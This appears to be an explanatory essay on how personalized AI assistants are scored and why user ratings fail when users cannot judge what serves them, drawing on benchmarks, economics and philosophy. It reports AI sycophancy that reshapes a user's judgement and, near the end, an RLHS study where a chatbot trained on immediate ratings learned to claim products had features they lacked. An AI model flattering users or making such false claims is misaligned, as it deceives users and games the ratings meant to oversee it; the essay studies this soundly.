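# Measuring personalization success when the user cannot judge what serves them

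## How personalized assistants are scored, and when users cannot judge them

A personalized AI assistant runs on a large language model and adapts its answers to what it knows about the user. It may explain how a drug works in clinical terms to someone who has mentioned being a nurse, and in everyday words to someone who has not. The generic assistant is the same assistant without information about the user, and the value of personalization lies in any difference between the two.

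Developers and researchers mostly judge personalization by people's reactions: whether users prefer the personalized answers, rate them highly, or come back. For many requests, these measures are enough. But people also use assistants to learn and to get advice on symptoms, savings and family quarrels. In these cases, a user can like an answer that does them no good and have no way of noticing. The right standard for evaluating personalized assistants is therefore an open question, and answering it starts with understanding how these systems work and what current scores count.

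### How an assistant adapts to one person

The simplest way to personalize an assistant is to put a user profile into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The profile might state that the user is 58, cooks without dairy and wants short replies. An assistant with stored memory also saves notes on what the user has said, and in later conversations it adds the notes that look relevant to the prompt. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all keep memories of this kind.

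The quality of an assistant's memory depends on how accurately it records facts about the user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model extract user traits from real chat logs and hired people to check them. Among the traits the checkers were unsure about, the most common fault was overgeneralization. For example, the model concluded from one translation request that the user "is learning French". In another case, it concluded from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of experience in marketing.

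A third method tunes a model to one person's ratings. The user compares candidate answers, and the developer then trains the model to produce answers this user would rate highly, or trains a separate scoring model to predict the user's ratings and pick among the model's answers. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of learning individual preferences on three datasets. Where users strongly disagreed with one another, the methods differed in performance by as much as 36%. Personalization also worsened the models' safety behaviour by up to 20%. Tuning to ratings ties the assistant most closely to the user's opinion, because that opinion is used both to train the assistant and to test it.

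### Win rates, ratings, engagement and AI judges

The commonest score is the win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer one assistant's answer to another's. Ties usually count as half a win:

win rate of A against B = (wins for A + ½ × ties) ÷ number of comparisons

If users compare 100 pairs of answers, choose A in 60, choose B in 30 and call 10 a tie, A's win rate is (60 + 5) ÷ 100, or 65%, counting each tie as half a win.

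With more than two assistants, evaluators need a way to put them all on one scale. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each assistant a positive number, its strength, and assumes that

probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose that A beats B 65% of the time and B beats a third assistant, C, 60% of the time. If C has a strength of 1, then B has a strength of 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, and A has a strength of 1.5 × (65 ÷ 35), or about 2.79. The model predicts that A would beat C in about 74% of comparisons (2.79 ÷ 3.79), although nobody has compared the two.

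However, only the ratios of strengths matter, so the ranking is the same whether all three assistants are excellent or all three are useless. Each assistant's single strength also combines the preferences of all users. A 65% win rate for A could mean that every user mildly prefers A, or that 65% of users always want A and the rest strongly dislike it. That difference matters for a product meant to suit individuals.

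Satisfaction is the user's rating of an answer, conversation or service at or near the time of use, typically a thumbs-up or a number of stars. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, including whether they return. Developers can measure it from usage logs without a survey, but it is ambiguous because a student may spend an hour with a tutor out of interest or confusion.

All of these scores depend on data from users, which is slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use an AI judge instead. This is a second language model that reads a description of the user and the assistant's answer, then grades how well the answer fits the description.

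### What the benchmarks count as success

Most recent benchmarks for personalization go one step further and simulate the user too. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, turned ten existing question sets, ranging from competition mathematics to medical exams, into tests of personalization. Language models wrote 100 fictional users and gave each one preferences for particular questions, such as little jargon or plenty of reassurance, with weights that add up to one. The model under test may question the simulated user for up to five turns before it answers. An AI judge then grades the answer on each preference, up to a maximum of 5, and the score is the weighted sum:

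PrefAlign = w₁ × g₁ + w₂ × g₂ + …

Here w is the weight of a preference and g is the answer's grade on it. An answer that earns 4 for plain wording (weight 0.7) and 2 for reassurance (weight 0.3) scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4.

Li and colleagues tested 21 models under three conditions: with no information about the user, with the chance to ask questions, and with the full list of preferences supplied at the start. In 61 of 210 pairings of a model with a question set, the answers after questioning fitted the user worse than the generic answers did. The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and seem to have changed things that were already fine. PrefDisco also scores correctness separately, which few such benchmarks do. Generic answers were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% for answers written with the full list of preferences and 60.1% for answers after questioning.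 Accuracy fell most in mathematics, but rose on some questions about everyday social reasoning. So even in a simulation, fit and correctness can diverge, and a benchmark that reported only fit would have missed this.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model remembers a user's preferences. Each of 100 synthetic users has ten preferences that come up in a long conversation history, some as plain statements and some as hints spread over several sessions, and three more that never come up and that the model has to infer from the others. For each of these 1,300 preferences, the model answers a question to which that preference is relevant. An AI judge scores open-ended answers from 1 to 5 on whether they show awareness of the preference, whether their content respects it, and whether they are helpful. The multiple-choice version was too easy, apparently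 because a model could often spot the odd option out without knowing anything about the user.

*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) also simulates the user's days, including places, weather and life events. In its 1,200 scenarios, an assistant succeeds by recognizing and fulfilling the user's intentions, both stated and implicit. GPT-5 scored 76.9 out of 100 for completing stated intentions and 48.9 for implicit ones. The eight areas of life come from a World Health Organization framework for measuring quality of life, but the benchmark cannot measure quality of life itself because simulated users have no real outcomes, such as exam results or recovery from an injury.

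The wider field has the same gap. Xu and colleagues list eighteen metrics for personalized assistants, including fit to preferences, empathy, privacy leaks and the ability to correct a user who starts from a false premise. None of them measures what happened to a real person afterwards.

Published results appear to conflict on whether AI judges can stand in for the user's opinion. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), an AI judge favoured the same answer as human raters in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports 90.14% agreement with the majority view of nine graduate students. But in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of assistants that write long research reports, four AI judges were no better at predicting which outputs real users had disliked than a judge that always guesses "liked". Always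 guessing "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time, because users liked two outputs for every one they disliked.

Agreement between the humans and the AI judges most likely depended on what information the humans used. The graduate students read the same profile as the AI judge, and the raters in *Personalized RewardBench* applied a written list of what a particular user wanted. Two readers of the same document tend to agree. The users of the research assistants instead judged by their own wishes, which the AI judges could not recover even with access to the users' papers and highlights.

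Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real conversations. People judged personalized answers to be no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while AI judges widely rated them as better. Judges can still make mistakes when they have a written record of the user. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) planted errors in replies to users with long histories and asked people and AI models to classify them. When a reply ignored a preference that still applied, people caught the error 94.4% of the time and the best AI judge caught it 63.9% of the time. The AI judges often noticed that something was wrong but mistook it for the opposite error, faulting the reply for using information it should have ignored. Highlighting the relevant passages barely helped.

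Better AI judges would close some of these gaps and predict the user's opinion more accurately, but they would not show how reliable that opinion is as evidence of what serves the user.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists studied this problem in consumer markets long before chatbots. In 1970 Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can find out their quality. *Search And Experience Goods* (Leahy, 2005) restates his definitions. A search good has qualities that the consumer can determine before purchase, while an experience good has qualities that the consumer cannot determine until later. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot evaluate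 in normal use.

Car repair is the standard example of a credence good, a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain that a driver can see whether the car runs after a repair, but not whether the engine needed replacing or only a small adjustment, because the car would run in either case. One would therefore expect the customer to be satisfied even if the repair was unnecessary.

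An assistant's answer can have all these kinds of quality at once. In a reply that recommends a painkiller, tone and length are search qualities, which the user can judge immediately. Whether the pain goes away is an experience quality. Whether the drug was the safest choice for someone with this user's kidneys is a credence quality, and most users will never find out. Users therefore have to rate the whole reply based on the parts they can judge. Personalization can raise that rating by improving tone and length for each user, without making the recommendation any safer.

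The garage analogy has limits. Dulleck and Kerschbamer write about sellers who know more than the buyer and may profit from cheating, but an assistant can mislead without anyone intending it, because its developer trained it on ratings that cover only what users can see.

### Why a user may be unable to judge

For some tasks, users can judge the result themselves. A user who wants an invitation in a warmer tone, with the date moved to Saturday, can see everything that matters by reading the result. If most people prefer the personalized version of such an invitation, it is better, so a win rate is a sufficient measure. On other tasks, the user's judgement can fail for four separate reasons.

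The user may lack the expertise to judge an answer. A tenant who asks whether a lease clause is enforceable may get a confident, well-organized reply and be unable to see a mistake that a housing lawyer would spot in a minute. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which an average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians may differ from other patients in more than knowledge, but the gap is consistent with informed patients turning down operations they do not need.

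The effects of an assistant's advice may come late. For example, a 30-year-old might follow a retirement investment plan that is easy to understand and pleasant to follow, but the result won't be known for about 35 years. Expertise helps less here than with the lease, because a financial adviser can check the plan's reasoning and fees but can't know how it will turn out.

Even after users know how things turned out, they cannot see what would have happened without the assistant's advice. Suppose a person with a cold takes a remedy that an assistant suggested and is well within a week. Most colds are over in about that time anyway, so the recovery does not show that the remedy helped. Finding out requires a comparison with similar people who did not take it, which one user's experience cannot provide, however long or careful it is.

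Finally, the assistant may alter the user's later judgement of it. A man describes a quarrel with his sister, and the assistant, which has learned that he responds well to support, takes his side. He becomes more confident that he was right, and so rates the advice as perceptive. This is an example of sycophancy, meaning unwarranted agreement with or approval of the user, and experimenters have measured its effects on users. In one respect his case is worse than those of the tenant, the saver and the patient, who lack a fact and would revise their opinions if they had it. The assistant has changed the brother's standard for good advice, so if he is asked again next month, he may only repeat the assistant's view.

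### An invented example: the tutor that students prefer

Suppose a university offers 200 introductory statistics students an AI tutor in two versions. The generic tutor asks for an attempt before it helps. The personalized tutor keeps a memory of each student, and for most of them that memory includes a note that they dislike being stuck. It shows these students the next step early, with examples from their favourite sport.

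In the first week, every student tries both tutors. The personalized tutor gets 130 votes, the generic one gets 50, and 20 students see no difference. Counting each tie as half a win, the personalized tutor's win rate is (130 + 10) ÷ 200 = 70%. The university then randomly assigns half of the students to each tutor for a month. Students with the personalized tutor give it 4.6 stars on average, compared with 4.0 for the generic one, and log in more often. An AI judge that reads the stored notes also favours the personalized tutor, which does what the notes describe.

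At the end of the month, all the students take a test without a tutor. Both groups averaged 50 points at the start. The generic group now averages 68 and the personalized group 62, so their learning gains, the improvements in what students can do without help, are 18 and 12 points. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, is 12 points, the personalized group is half a standard deviation behind.

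| What the university measures | Personalized tutor | Generic tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in week one | 70% | 30% |
| Average rating | 4.6 stars | 4.0 stars |
| Learning gain after a month | 12 points | 18 points |

Nobody in the example lied or chose carelessly. The students did not know enough statistics to see what they had failed to learn, and the test came weeks after the vote. Each student worked with only one tutor during the month, so even a student who scored 62 cannot tell what the other tutor would have done for them. Following a smooth explanation also feels much like being able to produce one, so the tutor may have raised the students' confidence in what they knew. Both groups improved, which makes it easier for a student to credit the tutor.

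The generic tutor is not necessarily better. Some of these students may need only a pass and would gladly give up six points for a less miserable month, while others want to become statisticians and would be dismayed to lose those points. Which tutor one judges better depends on what one thinks a personalized assistant is for, and there are four main views.

If the user's own verdict decides, the personalized tutor wins, because it is meant to serve the students and most of them chose it. On a second view, the user's later verdict decides, so the university should ask the students again once they have seen their marks and know how the other group did. On a third view, independently measured results decide, so the generic tutor wins on the test, whatever the students say before or after. On the last view, the quality of the user's decisions matters, so the university should find out whether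 each student, in choosing how to study, understood what the two tutors would do for them and picked the one that fitted what they cared about.

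## The case for the user's own verdict

In the invented university, most students voted for the personalized tutor and gave it more stars, and on one view that settles which tutor is better. The test results make this view look naive, but it has a serious argument behind it, with four premises:

1. People know their own aims and circumstances better than anyone else does.
2. People differ so much that no single standard suits them all.
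3. Anyone who judges on their behalf makes mistakes and has interests of their own.
4. People have a right to decide matters that mainly concern themselves.

If all this is true, a developer should score a personalized assistant by what each user thinks of it now. The claims about self-knowledge, differences and outsiders' mistakes are reasons to expect the user's verdict to be right. The claim about rights is not, since people can have a right to decide and still decide badly.

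### What users know about themselves

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that the most ordinary man or woman has "means of knowledge" about their own feelings and circumstances "immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. They also care far more than a stranger does about how their life goes. An outsider has to rely on general presumptions about people, which may be false or, even if true, easy to misapply to a particular person.

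In the tutor example, the university presumes that students take statistics to learn it, which is probably true of most of them. But one student may be caring for a sick parent and need only a pass. Her test scores don't show this, but it affects which tutor she prefers.

Mill was arguing against compulsion by law or public opinion, but his point about knowledge also applies to scoring a product, because whoever designs the score also has to assume something about what users want.

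### How much users differ

If everyone wanted the same things from an assistant, an outsider could find out what those things were once and apply the answer to everyone. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tested whether one ranking of models can serve everyone. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. For each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, they ranked 20 models by that user's votes alone, then measured how well that ranking correlated with the one from everyone's votes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings had the same order, and 0 that they were unrelated.

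With the Bradley-Terry model, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. With Elo, a method from chess that adjusts both players' ratings after each game, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that aggregate rankings do not reflect most users' individual preferences.

That may be true, but the figure of 0.04 probably exaggerates it. The average user in the study asked 59 questions, so each model appeared only about six times per user. A model that a user likes as much as its rivals would still win at least four of six contests about a third of the time by chance. Personal rankings built on so few votes would differ from the overall ranking even if everyone had identical tastes. The gap between the two methods is another reason to doubt the figure, because both used the same votes and people's tastes do not depend on the formula. A better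 test would split each user's votes in half and check whether the halves agree with each other more than with the overall ranking.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, work around the shortage of votes per person by estimating how tastes vary across the population. They fit a statistical model to 115,396 votes from the same website, now called Arena. In the model, each choice depends on the answers' style, their accuracy as graded by an AI judge, and the tastes of the person choosing. For a user with average tastes, an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the version without the table. Emoji divide people almost evenly, with 46% disliking them.

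Fradkin and colleagues then simulated a service that collects answers from ten models and picks one for each user. They compared it with always serving Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. The service had a predicted win rate of 54% when it picked using only the question, and 65% when it also used the user's tastes. Telling Gemini what the user likes did about as well, at 68%.

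These win rates are predictions from the fitted model, since nobody voted on the simulated service. The estimates treat every vote as if it came from a different person, so a lasting difference between people would look the same as a change in one person's mood. Someone might want a table today and plain prose tomorrow. That would make a stored profile less useful but strengthen the case for asking the user, because even a good record of her past choices would not show what she wants this time.

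If users differ this much, a majority vote is a poor way to respect their judgement. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) shows, in simulations based on Arena data, that a standard Bradley-Terry ranking can exclude from the top a model that a large group of users would all prefer to every model there. The argument therefore supports counting each person's verdict on the assistant that person uses, but not choosing everybody's assistant by the average win rate.

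### Whether outsiders can predict the verdict

An outsider could still judge success if they could reliably work out what each user wants. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* tests this most directly for personalized assistants. Its tool reads papers that a researcher has picked, infers a profile, proposes ways to tailor a report, and writes the report. With synthetic users, an AI judge preferred the tool's personalized proposals to generic ones more than 90% of the time. Five real users in an early pilot liked both kinds of proposal about equally, although all five preferred the finished personalized report to a generic one.

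In the main study, 21 computer science researchers each spent 90 minutes using the tool on their own questions and thinking aloud. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints included profiles that treated a detail of one paper as true of all their work, and proposals so narrow that the report would have left out useful material. The study identified nine common faults, all of which the automatic measures from the synthetic tests had missed. Even with a description of each fault and some examples, the AI judges did no better than always guessing "liked". *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* also surveyed 31 papers on personalization from a leading 2025 conference and found that only two included studies with real end users.

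Outsiders do better when they can learn from real reactions. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from more than 70,000 logged interactions with a Chinese AI assistant. The logs contain likes, dislikes and signs of annoyance, such as asking the same question again. In one task, a model reads a conversation and predicts whether the user reacted well or badly. The 2,000 cases are split evenly between good and bad reactions, so guessing would score 50%.

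| Judge | All cases right | Good reactions recognized | Bad reactions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 26 untrained models | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| Hunyuan 3 Preview, untrained | 64.3% | 95.6% | 33.1% |
| Hunyuan-based judge trained on real feedback | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

All 26 untrained models overestimated how favorably users had reacted. Hong and colleagues trained their own judge on about 17,000 conversations that users had liked or disliked. It performs only slightly better than Claude overall and recognizes fewer of the good reactions. Training on real feedback mainly made it better at detecting when users were unhappy. Prompting models to first infer what sort of person the user was also helped a little, raising their accuracy by about 4.5 points on average.

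Users' reactions are therefore partly predictable, which the study of research tools alone would not suggest. But the two tasks differ, and the UXBench cases may be easier to predict than everyday ones because AI models helped select them, partly for how credible and severe the failures were. The trained judge is still wrong more than one time in five, and it learned from users' own verdicts. Those verdicts are also scarce. In a sample of 40,000 conversations, Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes and more than 10,000 repeated questions. Users who have not noticed a mistake have no reason to register a dislike or repeat the question.

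Outside judges can also be partial. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged side-by-side comparisons, models from their own families had win rates of 75% to 84%. Companies have commercial reasons to prefer one measure to another, including reasons to prefer user ratings. Hong and colleagues, several of whom work on Tencent's assistant Yuanbao, start from the premise that AI products succeed by retaining active users. So a company may score its assistant by user feedback for its own benefit as well as out of deference to users.

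### The right to choose

Another argument is that people have a right to decide for themselves. Mill allowed others to offer a person advice, and even to press it on him, but "he himself is the final judge". On this argument the user's verdict deserves weight because it is hers, whether or not it is accurate, so evidence about who judges best cannot settle whose verdict should count.

The economist Robert Sugden defends a version of this case that does not assume people choose sensibly. Behavioural economists have shown that people's choices are often inconsistent, and many of them infer that policy should serve the preferences people would have without their errors. Sugden (2019) argues against the belief that such findings justify interventions once considered unacceptably paternalistic. One of his objections, restated in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, is that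 the idea of corrected preferences implies an "inner rational agent" for which psychology gives no grounds. If a user prefers a blunt answer on Monday and a gentle answer to the same question on Friday, there may be no true preference for an expert to recover.

In place of corrected preferences, Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, proposed a standard that does not require people's preferences to be coherent. Under this standard, people should have the opportunity, whenever they face a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences they then want to act on. Economists call this consumer sovereignty, and Sugden takes the word "sovereignty" literally in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*. A sovereign "expresses her will, and her subjects obey"; she does not submit her preference to an observer who decides how much it should count.

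The difficult case is someone who wants to limit her own later choices. A student might tell her tutor to withhold solutions until she has made an attempt, then want the rule lifted the night before a deadline. Sugden describes an ideal "responsible agent" who regards her future preferences as her own, even if they are not the ones she now wants to have. A tutor built for that person would lift the rule. The economist Christian Schubert objected that many people want constraints on their later selves and that this ideal leaves them out. Sugden replied that such wishes exist, for instance among people who fear an addiction, but are exceptional, and that the criterion may need amending to cover them. Such wishes may be more common among people who use an assistant to study.

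Sugden's argument is about markets and public policy, and only part of it carries over to scoring an assistant. It is a good reason to let users change an assistant's settings, turn personalization off or go elsewhere. Many already use more than one assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people recruited mainly through online technology forums, and 82% of the 170 who gave complete answers on this point used two or more. They chose each one for different reasons, such as ChatGPT's interface and the quality of Claude's answers. But the freedom to switch does not show a developer which of two tutors does more for a student, and the opportunity criterion gives no reason to treat the student's vote as evidence of that.

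### Four requests

How well the premises hold depends on what the user has asked for. All four hold for a woman who wants her meeting notes as a table. She can see the whole result, she knows what she will use it for, and the Arena votes suggest that plenty of people would want the opposite. An expert on layout could only guess at her taste, and the choice affects nobody else. Her verdict is therefore all a developer needs.

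A man asks for a quiet restaurant where he can take his father, who is hard of hearing. He knows what he needs from the evening, and he is entitled to choose where to eat. Public star ratings include the opinions of diners who like noise, and a booking site may earn a commission on the places it suggests. However, if the assistant asks for a rating as soon as he reads its suggestion, he can only rate how appealing the place sounds. After dinner he will know whether his father could follow the conversation. He won't know whether the restaurant next door would have been better, but he can easily try it next month. His verdict is therefore a good measure in this case if the developer waits until after dinner to ask for it.

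The case for the user's own verdict is weaker for the tax question. A freelance photographer asks whether he can deduct the full price of a laptop that he also uses to watch films. He knows how he uses it and whether he would rather save money or avoid any risk of trouble with the tax office, but he does not know the rule. The rule is the same for every taxpayer in his position, so the correct answer does not depend on taste. Advisers also make mistakes, and some have software to sell, but other people can check their advice against the law. The user's right to choose is weaker here too, since Mill limited that right to matters that mainly concern the person choosing, and other people bear some of the cost of unpaid tax.

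The photographer can rate the answer only by what he can see, and the Arena votes suggest that appearances strongly affect ratings. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a user with average tastes picks a perfectly accurate answer over an otherwise similar one with an accuracy grade of 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. Making an answer one standard deviation longer has a slightly bigger effect, with a win rate of 60%. Large errors matter more, with a grade of 7 beating a grade of 3 in 73% of cases. This is the pattern one would expect if users often miss moderate mistakes, although the AI judge's grades are imperfect and small errors do not matter for every question. Links, another visible feature, account for 42% of the predicted gain from telling Gemini about the user's tastes, and in the statistical model a broken link adds as much to that gain as a working one.

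Finally, suppose a 30-year-old asks an assistant which of two pension funds to choose. She will save £2,400 a year for 35 years, and both funds earn 5% a year before fees, but one charges 0.5% a year and the other 1.5%. She would end up with about £196,000 in the cheaper fund and about £160,000 in the more expensive one. If the assistant recommended the more expensive fund in friendly terms that suit her, she could easily give it five stars.

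There are still many reasons to respect the saver's verdict, even if she mistakenly prefers the more expensive fund. Only she can say whether she wants to retire early, how much risk she can live with, and whether she objects to owning shares in tobacco companies, and other savers would answer differently. The firm that runs the more expensive fund profits from her mistake, and even an honest adviser cannot know what markets will do. It is also her money and her old age, so she has a very clear right to choose. She lacks only the knowledge of which fund will get her what she wants.

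### Authority over goals and knowledge of means

The claim that a saver knows best can mean that she decides what her pension is for, or that she can tell which fund will achieve it. If she prefers a small, safe pension to a large, risky one, no further fact makes her wrong. But she can be wrong about which fund will achieve her aim, for example by miscalculating how much a 1.5% fee will cost her.

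Later in *On Liberty*, Mill considered a similar gap in the case of a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could pull the man back without infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. The saver does not desire to lose £36,000 either. If she wants the larger pension and gives five stars to the assistant that cost her part of it, her rating conflicts with her own goal, and taking it at face value would be a poor way to respect her.

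Mill's defence of people's right to make mistakes concerns errors that a person commits "against advice and warning". It does not support relying on the saver's rating, because she has had no warning and the only adviser she consulted is the one she is rating. So where a user lacks only knowledge of the means, the argument supports letting her decide what counts as success, but not treating her rating as good evidence that the assistant has succeeded.

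A defender can accept all this and reply that the saver's mistake about fees does not by itself entitle her bank, the assistant's developer or a regulator to choose the measure for her. Every outcome measure involves a choice of goal. Scoring assistants by the size of her pension at 65, for example, would penalize one that helped her to retire at 58 on less, or to avoid a fund whose swings would keep her awake. An assistant trained on that score would advise her according to somebody else's idea of a good retirement. It would be more respectful to show her what the fees cost and ask her again, though the defence would then rest more on her later verdict than on her first.

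This argument works well against a developer who replaces the user's rating with an outcome the developer prefers, without asking her. It is much weaker against measuring outcomes in general. Mill mainly opposed coercion, and Sugden is concerned with people's opportunities, but calculating a fund's fees coerces no one and removes no option. Users can also choose the measure themselves. The saver might say that she wants the largest pension she can get at moderate risk, and let someone competent check which fund offers that, much as people leave their accounts to an accountant. She would still set the goal, although her star rating would play no part in the check.

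The question is harder when the assistant has changed the user's goal. The man who quarrelled with his sister may by now want an assistant that takes his side, and say so sincerely. On Sugden's account, that preference is his own and he is responsible for acting on it. The opportunity criterion covers whatever people want, "whether their reasons for wanting it are good, bad or non-existent". Anyone who defends the user's verdict must therefore either accept the man's rating or explain why a preference the assistant helped to create should count for less than one he already had.

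## The case for the user's later and better informed verdict

If the saver learns what the fees will cost her and withdraws her five-star rating, she still sets the goal and has only corrected a mistake about the means. On this view, an assistant succeeds if the user would approve of its help after seeing the results or learning the relevant facts. The view keeps most of the argument for the user's own verdict and drops only the assumption that users already know enough when they give a rating.

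A later verdict is better informed only if the user has learned something in the meantime. A year after taking a remedy for a cold, a man may know no more about whether it worked than he did that week. Users can also become better informed without waiting. The saver can learn about the fees today, 35 years before she retires, if someone does the sum for her.

### Informed preferences

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's actual preferences, which show in choices and statements, from informed preferences, which the person would have if they had and fully used all the relevant information. He called an actual preference that conflicts with the informed one a mistaken preference. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Medicine A would work and B would not,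 so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi held that ethics and welfare economics should count the informed preference.

Harsanyi did not mean that experts should choose people's goals. A drug addict may enjoy the drug and also know that it could ruin his health and family life. Harsanyi holds that the only way to discover this man's true interests is to find out what the man himself concludes after weighing the facts. People with the same facts can reach opposite conclusions. Most dying patients in severe pain would presumably want strong painkillers, but Freud refused them because he preferred to think clearly.

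Harsanyi's theory relies on what a person would prefer now, given reasonable expectations about the future, rather than on what they will prefer later. On his account, the opinion a user holds in ten years is therefore only evidence of what she would want today if she knew more.

A fully informed person may want different things from the person who needs help. Someone who knew everything about pensions would have no use for a beginner's guide to fees, but a saver might need one. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2003) avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. He imagines a person, A, and an idealized version, A+, who knows all the facts about A and reasons without error. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to seek it, supposing that A+ had to take A's place. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves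 milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids.

Nobody can interview Lonnie-Plus, but Railton thinks people often learn their interests by trial and error. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and recovers. After several such trips he wants clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without knowing why. Railton admits that this learning is unreliable and that people can live a normal life without ever recognizing some of their most basic interests. He expects it to work best where results give clear feedback and the matter needs no specialist knowledge, but many questions about health and money meet neither condition.

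### "As judged by themselves"

The same idea appears in public policy. A nudge changes how options are presented in order to steer people's choices without removing any options, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that the aim should be to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which gives drivers a better route than they would find themselves to a destination they have chosen.

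The test is easy to apply when people already have a goal or want help with self-control. Edna, a character Sunstein invented, has long meant to join her university's retirement plan and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. A student who tells her tutor to withhold solutions wants help with self-control. Sugden had guessed that few people would admit to such problems, so Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some issue of self-control. His question began with the statement that many people believe they have one, which may have encouraged some to agree.

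The test does not settle the case of Mary, another of Sunstein's characters. She is happy with her default health plan, which is cheap and has limited cover, but she would have been just as happy with an expensive default that covered more. Either way, she judges herself better off. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* raises an objection close to Sugden's, that people may have no stable preference for the test to consult. Sunstein's answer is to look directly at Mary's welfare, or to find out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, adds that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test.

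An assistant that picked Mary's plan for her would get a good follow-up rating whichever one it picked.

### Asking the user again

Developers can collect a better informed verdict by repeating the original rating survey after a delay. They can also ask about regret, for example whether the user would make the same choice again, as doctors do with standard questionnaires about treatment decisions. Or they can show users facts that were hidden from them, such as fees or test results, and ask for a new rating.

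The university with the two statistics tutors could use the last of these. Suppose it tells all 200 students that the personalized group gained 12 points on average and the generic group 18. Of the 130 students who had voted for the personalized tutor, 70 switch to the generic one, and nobody else changes their vote. The personalized tutor now has 60 votes, the generic one has 120, and 20 students still see no difference. The personalized tutor's win rate falls from 70% to (60 + 10) ÷ 200 = 35%.

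The 60 students who stay with the personalized tutor may think the easier month was worth the lost points. The university would have learned much less if it had asked again after a month without showing them the results.

### Training on simulated hindsight

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a variant, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees simulated consequences before rating the answer.

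Their argument concerns what a rater has to estimate. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice before her television arrives is predicting how useful the television will be, and that prediction depends partly on what the chatbot told her. Suppose she needs an 8K screen, and a suitable set is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. The listing does not give the resolution, and only 20% of such sets have 8K, but the chatbot has made her 90% sure that this one does. Then:

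value she expects = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

value at the true odds = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

Training a chatbot on a user's immediate rating rewards it for raising the user's hopes. In RLHS, a simulation without access to the conversation generates the outcome, so false promises do not help the chatbot at that stage. The simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors do not depend on what the chatbot said.

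In their main setting, an online shop, training works as follows:

1. The chatbot sees a table of three products, with a price and eight features for each. The simulated shopper cannot see the features and has to ask.
2. The shopper reads the chatbot's answers and buys one product or none.
3. The simulation reveals the outcome, either in part, such as whether the product meets the shopper's requirement, or in full.
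4. An AI evaluator standing in for a human one compares two such interactions, including their outcomes, and picks the better service.
5. A training algorithm uses 10,000 of these comparisons to make the chatbot behave more like the preferred versions.

Liang and colleagues also scored what the shopper really got, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays £1,000 when the cheapest suitable option costs £800 scores 0.8.

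When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the researchers used ratings made with hindsight instead, satisfaction and true utility both rose. They found similar results for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

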